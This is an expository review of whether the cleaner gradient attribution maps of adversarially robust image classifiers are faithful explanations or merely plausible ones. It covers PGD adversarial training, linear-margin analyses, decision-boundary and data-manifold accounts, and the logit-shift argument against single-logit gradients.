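# Plausibility and faithfulness of explanations from adversarially robust image classifiers

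## Robust classifiers, attribution maps, and the difference between convincing and faithful explanations

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network trained to make its answer hard to change with slight alterations to the image. Researchers developed this training as a defence against attack. As a side effect, maps of the pixels a robust classifier is sensitive to show edges, outlines and recognisable parts of the object, whereas the same maps from an ordinary classifier look like static. Researchers dispute whether the clearer maps are better explanations. The dispute matters in practice because ordinary classifiers make fewer mistakes on unaltered images, so a developer who cares most about accuracy has reason to deploy one instead of a robust model.

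### From pixels to a score and back

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A standard model is trained this way on unmodified data, with no defence against attack.

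The simplest way to ask which pixels matter is to differentiate. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so that each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its class score S:

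S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the input gradient, which can be computed with one backward pass through the network. To display it, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three channels for colour images. The result is an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its supposed importance to a prediction. Later methods build on this. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

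Some studies use the gradient of a logit and others the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient equals the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients minus the gradient of the correct class's logit. It therefore mixes evidence for the correct class with evidence for other classes. It also shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, although rescaling for display hides this.

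Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen class, rather than describing a particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues keep the network fixed, start with an all-zero image, and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The same method works on any unit inside the network.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

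*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a change too small to notice but chosen to alter a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that the same altered image often misleads other networks with different architectures or training data.

Adversarial training is the defence behind most of the models discussed below. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as one optimisation problem inside another:

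minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L, while the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, which can be measured with different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, whereas the ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows every number to change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.314 allows a change of about 80 steps if only one number changes, but only about one and a half steps per number if the change is spread evenly.

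Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the projection Π to bring back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. This is the ℓ∞ version; for ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself. After these rounds, the network is trained on the perturbed image as usual. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but they acknowledge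 that isolated worse perturbations could exist.

A classifier's robustness is an empirical matter and a matter of degree. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 model classified 92.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.08% under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255. Adversarial training against attacks of the same size lowered clean accuracy to 86.5% and raised accuracy under attack to 57.8%, so the model still misclassified about two in five attacked images.

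PGD and gradient-based attribution maps both use a derivative with respect to the input pixels, though PGD usually differentiates the loss and the maps usually differentiate a logit. Adversarial training with PGD therefore acts directly on the quantity that people later look at for an explanation.

### The observation that began the debate

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and robust models for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), CIFAR-10, and a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection with broad animal classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They made only minor adjustments to the gradients before plotting, clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean for the photographs and rescaling the rest. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other visible structure of the object, while the standard models' gradients showed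 no coherent pattern. Earlier work had needed additional techniques, such as averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, to get anything so legible from a standard network.

In a second experiment, the team ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. On the animal photographs, for example, they allowed an ℓ2 distance of 40, compared with 1 in training. The images produced with a standard model looked like the originals with noise added, while those produced with a robust model took on features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class.

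Tsipras and colleagues explain both results by arguing that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them too should come closer to human vision. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they supported it with pictures for readers to compare by eye and did not measure what the robust model relied on for any given prediction. They call these experiments exploratory. The effect was also not entirely new or specific to adversarial training. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding earlier, on digits and characters, that penalising a classifier's input gradients also makes those gradients look more human-aligned.

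Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, meaning that people recognise their structure as belonging to the object in the image. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) show this alignment again for ResNet50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet at several ℓ∞ budgets. They still call it surprising, since the training objective does not include interpretability.

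In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) measure the resemblance between an image and its gradient with an alignment score, which is the absolute value of their inner product divided by the gradient's length. They warn against equating this score with interpretability. The background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to the inner product, even where the absence of a stroke distinguishes one digit from another.

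### Plausible and faithful

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may do more damage than an obviously poor one, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

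They conclude from this that human approval should play no part in tests of faithfulness, a rule that much work on images has broken. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" evidence are unsuitable for a related reason. They record what a model ought to use, but an explanation also has to work when the model's prediction is wrong.

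An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

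In image research too, some tests of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they entered boxes derived from their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The boxes had an error of 46.4%, which is creditable for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9%. But the contest compared the maps with boxes around objects, so a map that correctly showed a network's dependence on the background would have scored worse. Measures that count how many highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn outline have the same defect, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, rightly class them as measures of plausibility. Opinion surveys also have this defect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal,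 Alam and Rastogi (2026) had 65 people rate maps from adversarially trained models, with and without an added smoothing step. The ratings measured perceived trustworthiness, and they tested faithfulness separately by altering pixels.

There is less agreement on what should replace visual inspection. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a clear standard that an explanation should identify every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. It also cites experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which some attribution methods proved insensitive to the model's parameters or to the training labels, a fault that looking at the maps does not reveal. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect and relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied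 Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Because explanations simplify and so lose information, Jacovi and Goldberg want to know how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is simply faithful or not.

### What a gradient gets right, and what a map can match

An input gradient is the exact slope of the score at the given image, except at the rare points where a network has no derivative. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, a tiny increase in that pixel raises the score by about half that amount, whether the model is standard or robust. A noisy gradient is therefore as accurate as a tidy one, but a viewer can still be wrong to conclude from it that certain pixels drove the decision. That conclusion concerns what would have happened if the pixels had been substantially different or absent, which the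 slope at one point may not determine. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) make a similar complaint in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. They argue that gradients are by-products of a network's computation, not the parts from which it builds a prediction, so interpreting them as measures of importance is ambiguous.

One of their illustrations is a photograph of a cat beside a litter box, which a classifier labels "cat" because of the litter box. Some invented arithmetic shows how the gradient could mislead here. Let c be the visible share of the cat and b the visible share of the box, and let the logit for "cat" be

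0.5c + 7 · min(1, 2b)

When the cat and the box are both fully visible, the logit is 7.5. Removing the cat lowers it only to 7, while removing the box lowers it to 0.5. Yet the slope with respect to the box is zero, because the box's contribution has already reached its maximum, and the slope with respect to the cat is 0.5. A gradient map of this model would therefore show only the cat. Every value in the map would be correct, but it would mislead a viewer about why the model predicted "cat".

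An attribution map of this photograph might agree with any of three things. One is what the model relies on, here mostly the litter box. A map is faithful if it agrees with this reliance, which researchers can check by changing the image and measuring how the same model's output changes.

Image features can also carry information about the label that a given model doesn't use. If litter boxes appear mainly in photographs of cats, a litter box helps predict the label "cat". So does the cat's outline, and so may patterns in the pixels too faint for people to see. A researcher could train a new classifier on the litter box alone to confirm that it predicts the label in this dataset, but that wouldn't show whether the original model used it.

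The last is the viewer's expectation, which is simply the cat. Plausibility is agreement with that.

The features a model uses, the features that predict the label in the data, and the features a viewer expects to see are sometimes the same. If a model recognises cats by their outlines, and outlines predict the label in the data, a faithful attribution map will also look convincing. Such cases don't help decide what a clear map is evidence of, because a map that merely traced the object would look the same. The informative cases are those where the three differ, such as when the background determines the prediction.

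### Two inferences

The first disputed inference is that a map that looks like the object shows what the model used. This is attractive for robust models because adversarial training may have made the model rely more on visible structure, and the clean gradient would then reflect a real change. But training may also have changed the gradient's appearance more than it changed the basis for the model's decisions. A picture alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and researchers already build on the first. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to guide the construction of counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would have to change for a different label. It describes the resulting directions as ones that the robust model uses internally.

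The second inference is from one model to another. An auditor who cannot interpret a deployed standard model's gradients may train a robust model on the same data, examine it as a proxy, and report the findings as if they held for both. Even a perfectly faithful map of the proxy would not be enough to show how the deployed model makes its predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, an assumption behind many tests of explanations: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A robust and a standard model do not make the same predictions. Given the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues report, the two must disagree on at least 5.7% of clean test images, and they disagree far more often under attack. They may still rely on much of the same information, including the same misleading background, but this has to be shown for each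 pair of models and each pattern.

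## Why adversarial training changes a model's input gradients

Training can change a network's input gradient only by changing the function the network computes, but that change can be slight in every other respect. For example, the function x + 0.001·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the slope of x is always 1. A network that lost small, rapid oscillations like these would have much less noisy gradients and nearly the same scores. A network that stopped using certain pixels would also have less noisy gradients, but this change matters far more to anyone reading a gradient map. Research into why the gradients become less noisy has partly separated these cases, starting with linear classifiers, where the effect of an attack has an exact formula.

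### What an attack costs a linear classifier

Suppose that a classifier separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a weighted sum w·x. The product y·w·x, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε adds a perturbation δ, which changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Each term involves a single pixel, so the attacker can minimise each one separately by setting δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Every pixel then costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|, and the worst-case margin is

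min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·w·(x + δ) = y·w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The weights of a linear score are also its input gradient. Training on attacked images therefore rewards a larger ordinary margin and penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

Many small weights can together add more to this penalty than one large weight. If one pixel has a weight of 1 and a hundred others have weights of 0.05, a budget of 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.6, and the hundred small weights account for 0.5 of that.

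*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives this result for logistic regression, whose loss under attack becomes log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·w·x)) if the constant term is left out. It also reports that the weights of an adversarially trained digit network looked more localised and easier to interpret, an early example of the visual effect. The penalty resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the norm is inside the loss, so the penalty fades once the classifier is confident enough for the exponential to be close to zero. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) adds that, at moderate budgets, training spends much of its time where the loss is nearly linear, and there the penalty acts as if it were added to the loss.

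*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives how adversarial training changes individual weights. It measures the strength of an input feature, such as a pixel, by the average of y·xᵢ over the data, after centring the feature between the two classes. One training step on an attacked example moves the weight wᵢ in proportion to y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). The first term pulls the weight towards the feature's real association with the label, and the second pulls it towards zero. On average, the weights of features weaker than ε shrink towards zero. Standard training lacks the second term, so many weak features can end up with sizeable weights. The theorem covers a single idealised step in a one-layer model, for groups of features that are independent of the rest once the label is known. Within those limits, a pixel that fades from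 the attribution map has also stopped contributing to the score, so the map reflects a change in what the classifier uses.

Chalasani and colleagues found a similar effect in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Adversarial training made the integrated-gradients maps sparser, with fewer pixels carrying most of the attribution, and reduced accuracy only slightly. Ordinary ℓ1 weight decay worked nearly as well for logistic regression but much worse for convolutional networks of comparable accuracy. In a deep network, the input gradient is distinct from the weights, and penalizing the weights evidently does not have the same effect as adversarial training.

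The formula also depends on the attacker's norm. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does the most damage by moving along w, which reduces the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.4, so only training against the ℓ∞ attack favors the vector with a zero in it.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Sparsity alone does not explain why a gradient should look like the image. Etmann and colleagues approach the resemblance through distance. They define a classifier's robustness at an image as the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image that it would classify differently, which is the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear score w·x, this distance is

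|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the image and the weights. The left-hand side is also their alignment score, because w is the gradient. For any one image, moving the boundary further away and turning the gradient towards the image are the same operation.

Take an image of two pixels, x = (3, 4), whose length is 5. With weights (1, 0), the classifier ignores the second pixel, the boundary is 3 away, and the cosine between the weights and the image is 0.6. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, the distance is 5 and the cosine is 1, the largest values any weights can give. If the attacker works in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the distance is |w·x| divided by ‖w‖₁, and the weights (0, 1) give the largest distance, 4.

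| Weights | Cosine with x | ℓ2 distance to boundary | ℓ∞ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 3.57 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

For a single image, the best weights against an ℓ2 attack are a copy of the image, and the best weights against an ℓ∞ attack keep only its brightest pixel. Both would make tidy gradient maps. But a real classifier has to handle many images, and a linear one has the same gradient for all of them, so it can only roughly approximate the best weights for each. A deep network has more freedom because its gradient varies from image to image.

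Non-linearity also weakens the link between distance and alignment. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Etmann and colleagues prove that each logit of such a network equals the inner product of the image and the logit's gradient, plus a contribution from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Distance and alignment nearly coincide when the biases contribute little, but a distant boundary implies little about the gradient when they contribute a lot. The link is weaker still because the distance depends on the difference between two competing logits, whereas a map usually shows the gradient of one.

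To see how much this matters, they trained MNIST and ImageNet models to different degrees of robustness, using a penalty on the length of the loss gradient rather than adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, but on MNIST it levelled off at about the point where the biases became a large part of the scores. Across individual images, alignment and robustness correlated strongly on MNIST but not visibly on ImageNet. A clearer map for one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the model's prediction for it is especially robust.

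On ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues found that the median inner product between the image and the gradient, before taking absolute values, was close to zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it. Greater robustness made the inner product larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The score also changes with the colour space and the normalisation of the pixels, neither of which is related to how well a person understands the map.

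### Gradients as descriptions of the boundary

A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to its decision boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, regard this perpendicular direction, the boundary's normal, as the only faithful explanation of a linear classification. Their account does not depend on the gradient resembling the image.

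A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and applies a different linear function in each. If the nearest stretch of decision boundary crosses the region that contains the image, the gradient is normal to that stretch. Otherwise, the gradient is normal to the boundary that the region's linear function would produce if it extended beyond the region, and the network may have no such boundary. Wang and colleagues argue that robust training reduces the difference between the gradient and the normal to the nearest boundary. They prove only that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the image, it differs from that normal by at most λ times the distance to the boundary. Robust training also pushes the boundary away, so the bound tightens only if λ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

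Their measurements support this. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The ℓ2 difference was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50, 1.61 for one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On CIFAR-10 it was 59.9 for the standard model and 1.23 for a robust one. Some of this drop must come from the size of the gradients rather than their direction. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so a difference of 59.9 means the standard model's raw gradients are large, and adversarial training shrinks gradients.

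Better agreement with the boundary also doesn't fully explain why the maps look clean. If it did, a standard model's map should become clean when the gradient is computed at the nearest boundary point instead of at the image. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the attribution fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The share was 47% for the standard ImageNet model and 60% for the ℓ2-trained model, whichever point they used. Only changing the model improved the map, which suggests that the boundary itself differs between the two models. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that one stretch of boundary provides too little information, and they average gradients along the path from the boundary point to the image. This raised the standard model's share to 54%, but averaging over noisy copies of the image gave 55%.

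These boxes measure plausibility, which suits the question of why a map looks good, but they don't show whether the model's decision boundary makes sense to people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, on images generated to expose disagreements over categories. In earlier work with such images, people tended to side with robust models over standard ones, but the boundaries of these four models still differed markedly from human judgements. A gradient can describe a boundary accurately and show recognisable edges even when people would draw that boundary elsewhere.

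### Directions in which photographs do not vary

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, so researchers often assume that real photographs occupy a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small step along the surface gives another plausible photograph, while a step off it gives an image no camera would record. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that robust models have clean gradients because they are comparatively insensitive to steps off the surface.

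The mathematics behind this is short. Tiny random noise u changes the score by about ∇f·u, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, only the off-manifold part of the gradient matters. Therefore

(squared score change from off-manifold noise) / (squared score change from all noise) = ‖off-manifold part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

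If the gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 1 away from it, both ratios are 1/10. Srinivas and colleagues state this as a theorem that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are equivalent. The theorem doesn't explain why training would produce either property.

Robust training treats on-manifold and off-manifold directions alike, since an attacker may move in any direction within the budget. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss depends only on scores at real images, and that lowering it requires the model to respond to differences among them. Penalizing the gradient can therefore conflict with accuracy along the manifold but not away from it, so training removes the off-manifold part of the gradient first. They acknowledge that this argument is not a proof.

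A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still highlight an irrelevant but natural-looking background. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues separate each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given full knowledge of the data, are zero on the distractor. They hypothesise that people recognise gradients as aligned exactly when the gradients are confined to the signal.

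Signal is defined statistically, so a litter box that appears mainly with cats counts as signal. A Bayes-optimal classifier may then have gradients on the litter box, and a faithful map would show them. Srinivas and colleagues note that large, varied datasets may have no distractor, because even the background correlates with the class. Their account then gives no reason to expect the gradient to pick out the object.

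They tested the account by training ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the directions of the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Their stand-in for an ideal gradient was the direction in which a picture becomes more probable according to a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They compared each classifier's gradient with this direction using an automatic measure of visual similarity.

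Models fell into three regimes as training put more weight on robustness, and their gradients improved only up to a point. Weakly robust models were accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients looked poor. Models in an intermediate range, which Srinivas and colleagues call Bayes-aligned, kept most of their accuracy, became less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, and had the gradients most similar to those of the diffusion model. Beyond that range, excessively robust models also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, their accuracy fell steeply, and their gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's. Gradient similarity rose and fell in the same way on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet.

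The comparison with a diffusion model is limited as a test of faithfulness because the diffusion model contains no information about how the particular classifier makes its decisions. A high score shows that the classifier's gradient looks like a natural change to the image. A separate experiment by Srinivas and colleagues comes closer to measuring what the classifier uses. They added an uninformative letter "A" to MNIST images, adapting a design that Shah and colleagues had used to study feature leakage, in which a map highlights places where evidence appears only in other images. Srinivas and colleagues then put noise on either the digit or the letter and measured the change in the output. The standard model's output changed less with noise on the letter than with noise on the digit, and the contrast was much greater for the robust model. Adversarial training had reduced a real dependence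 on the letter, at least in a case where the researchers knew which part was irrelevant.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore and Ganguli, 2026) later reported a related finding. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension of the network's "perceptual manifold" (roughly, the set of inputs it assigns to a class) fell. This fits the idea that robust models respond to fewer kinds of change, although the perceptual manifold is defined by the network's classifications, unlike the data manifold, which is defined by the photographs.

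### Sparsity and the norm of the attack

The linear formula showed that an ℓ∞ attack penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues extended this to two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer, for problems with two classes. They analyse a training objective with three parts:

average loss on clean images + average worst-case shift of the score within the budget + λ · weight decay

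The middle part measures how far an attacker could push the score towards the wrong class. This objective is the same as adversarial training only for certain loss functions, which do not include cross-entropy, but the two methods behaved very similarly in the experiments.

The theorem concerns a limit. The number of training images n and the number of hidden units m grow without bound, while the budget ε and the coefficient λ shrink to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove that a subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers that achieve this loss, it is one that minimises

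average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · complexity of f

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity is the Barron semi-norm. This semi-norm measures how large the weights of an infinitely wide network must be to represent f. For a linear score, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. If the attacks use the ℓ2 norm, the gradient term becomes an ℓ2 norm.

The result requires the budget ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√n and 1/√m, and λ to shrink at the same rate as ε. One valid choice is m = n with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The loss must not change too abruptly with the score, and a classifier that gives the same confident answer for every input must do worse than the best classifier. The data must also have a continuous density for each class, and the combined density must be positive everywhere in the region considered. Photographs confined to a thin surface would violate this last condition, so the theorem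 and the manifold account cannot both describe the same data literally.

Because the perturbation budget in the theorem shrinks to zero, the penalty only breaks ties between equally good classifiers. The larger budgets used in practice often do more than that. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model lost clean accuracy, so adversarial training was not just choosing among the best available classifiers.

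Lunk and colleagues also measured the gradients of deeper networks, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. Even small ℓ∞ budgets, which barely affected accuracy, lowered the average ℓ1 norm and brought more gradient entries close to zero. Very few entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most values are negligible. Counting small entries is an imperfect test, since multiplying every gradient by one half would also raise the count. They therefore used Hoyer sparsity as well, which ignores overall scale. For a gradient g with d entries it is

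(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

and runs from 0, when all entries have equal size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. In two-layer networks that told frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 images, standard training gave about 0.12, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training gave 0.20 and the objective in the theorem gave 0.22.

Independent Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so the adversarially trained networks' gradients were about as sparse as noise. Robust gradients must therefore be legible largely because of where their large and small values fall, which Hoyer sparsity does not measure.

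Training with ℓ2 attacks supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but Hoyer sparsity barely changed and fell slightly at larger attack budgets. Yet Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients of ℓ2-trained models, among others, resemble natural changes to an image. Sparsity and perceptual alignment are therefore separate effects, and the theorem explains only sparsity. Bhusal and colleagues also report that adversarial training made maps sparser but reduced one kind of stability.

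These findings give some support to the view that robust models' maps are more faithful. The maps change because training has changed the function, not because anyone has edited the gradients. In the linear analysis and the experiment with the letter "A", the model depends less on weak or irrelevant pixels. But the attack norm also affects how the map looks, and a developer chooses that norm for reasons unrelated to explanation.

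Lunk and colleagues isolate this influence using two-dimensional test data. Inside a central square, each point is equally likely to have either label, so no boundary there is more accurate than any other. Standard training produced a boundary that wound back and forth to fit individual points. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced straight stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one of the two inputs. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary, where the gradient involves both. Each gradient correctly describes its own model, but concluding from the ℓ∞ model that only one input matters in that part of the data would mistake an effect of the chosen attack for a property of the data. The conclusion would not hold for a standard model trained on the same points.

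## How a gradient can look right without showing what drives the decision

A gradient can describe a class score exactly and still mislead about the model's decision, because the score includes information that doesn't affect the prediction. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so anything that raises all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it does alter the gradient of each logit, and many attribution maps show the gradient of a single logit.

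### Adding one function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this property to argue against such maps. Suppose a two-class network outputs logits of (2, 1) for an image whose first pixel, x₁, equals 1. The first class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Adding g(x) = 5x₁ to both logits changes them to (7, 6), but they still differ by 1, so the probability is still 0.73. The added term cancels in the same way for every other image, so the old and new networks always make the same predictions with the same confidence.

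But their maps differ. Suppose the image has a second pixel, x₂. The first logit originally has slopes of 0.1 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, while the second logit has slopes of 0.1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂.

| | Original network | After adding 5x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 1) | (7, 6) |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of logit 1 | (0.1, 1) | (5.1, 1) |
| Gradient of logit 1 minus logit 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
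| Gradient of the loss for class 1 | (0, −0.27) | (0, −0.27) |

A gradient map of the first logit highlights x₂ in the original network and x₁ in the altered one, yet a small change in x₁ does not change either network's prediction. Since g can be any function, its gradient could even trace the object's outline. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own.

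The remedy, given in the last two rows of the table, is to use the gradient of a logit difference or of the loss, because the added function cancels in both. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients, so a shared term in the logits cannot account for the contrast they saw between robust and standard models. The two-class analyses by Lunk and colleagues also avoid the problem, because they use one score whose sign gives the prediction, and such a score already acts as a difference. Simonyan and colleagues, however, differentiated a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret list later methods that do the same, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at an internal layer.

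Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem. Its loss also depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it constrains the differences between logits but doesn't directly constrain any term added equally to all of them.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that tiny oscillations can also distort loss gradients, and that noise left over from training can dominate these gradients when they shrink towards zero for a confident prediction. The gradient of a logit difference does not vanish like this, but it requires choosing which competing class's logit to subtract.

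### Logits as a model of what images look like

Nobody adds g deliberately in ordinary training, so the practical question is what the shared part of the logits contains. Srinivas and Fleuret approach it by treating the classifier as if it also modelled the images themselves. They define a joint probability density for an image x and a class i,

p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where fᵢ is the logit and Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Working out the probability of each class for a given image from this density gives back the ordinary softmax. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

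∇ₓ log p(x | y = i) = ∇ₓ fᵢ(x)

The logit gradient therefore points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class, according to a density model implicit in the classifier. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the density of every class by exp(g(x)), which changes which images count as typical but not which class is more probable for any image. A gradient for "bird" may thus show how to make the photograph a more typical picture of a bird, including properties that pictures of aeroplanes share, when the viewer wanted to know what distinguishes the two.

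Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that gradients look structured when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared a standard network with three others, each trained with an extra term. The first term, called score matching, brings the logit gradients closer to those of the real density. The second has the opposite effect, and the third penalises the length of the gradient. To compare the implicit densities, they generated images by gradient ascent on each network's logits and measured how often an independently trained classifier assigned them to the intended class. It did so for 59% of images from the standard network, 73% with score matching, 80% with the gradient penalty and 16% with the opposite term. The attribution maps broadly followed the same pattern,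 and the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks produced the clearest ones. Score matching lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 78.0% to 72.2%.

They also replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant and recorded how well the network still classified the images. It did so best when the maps came from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks. This held even when the standard network was tested, where those maps beat the network's own gradients. The experiment does not show why. All these networks may rely on much the same pixels, or the cleaner maps may simply be better at finding the object. Any map that finds the object well would also identify background that the standard network can lose without harm.

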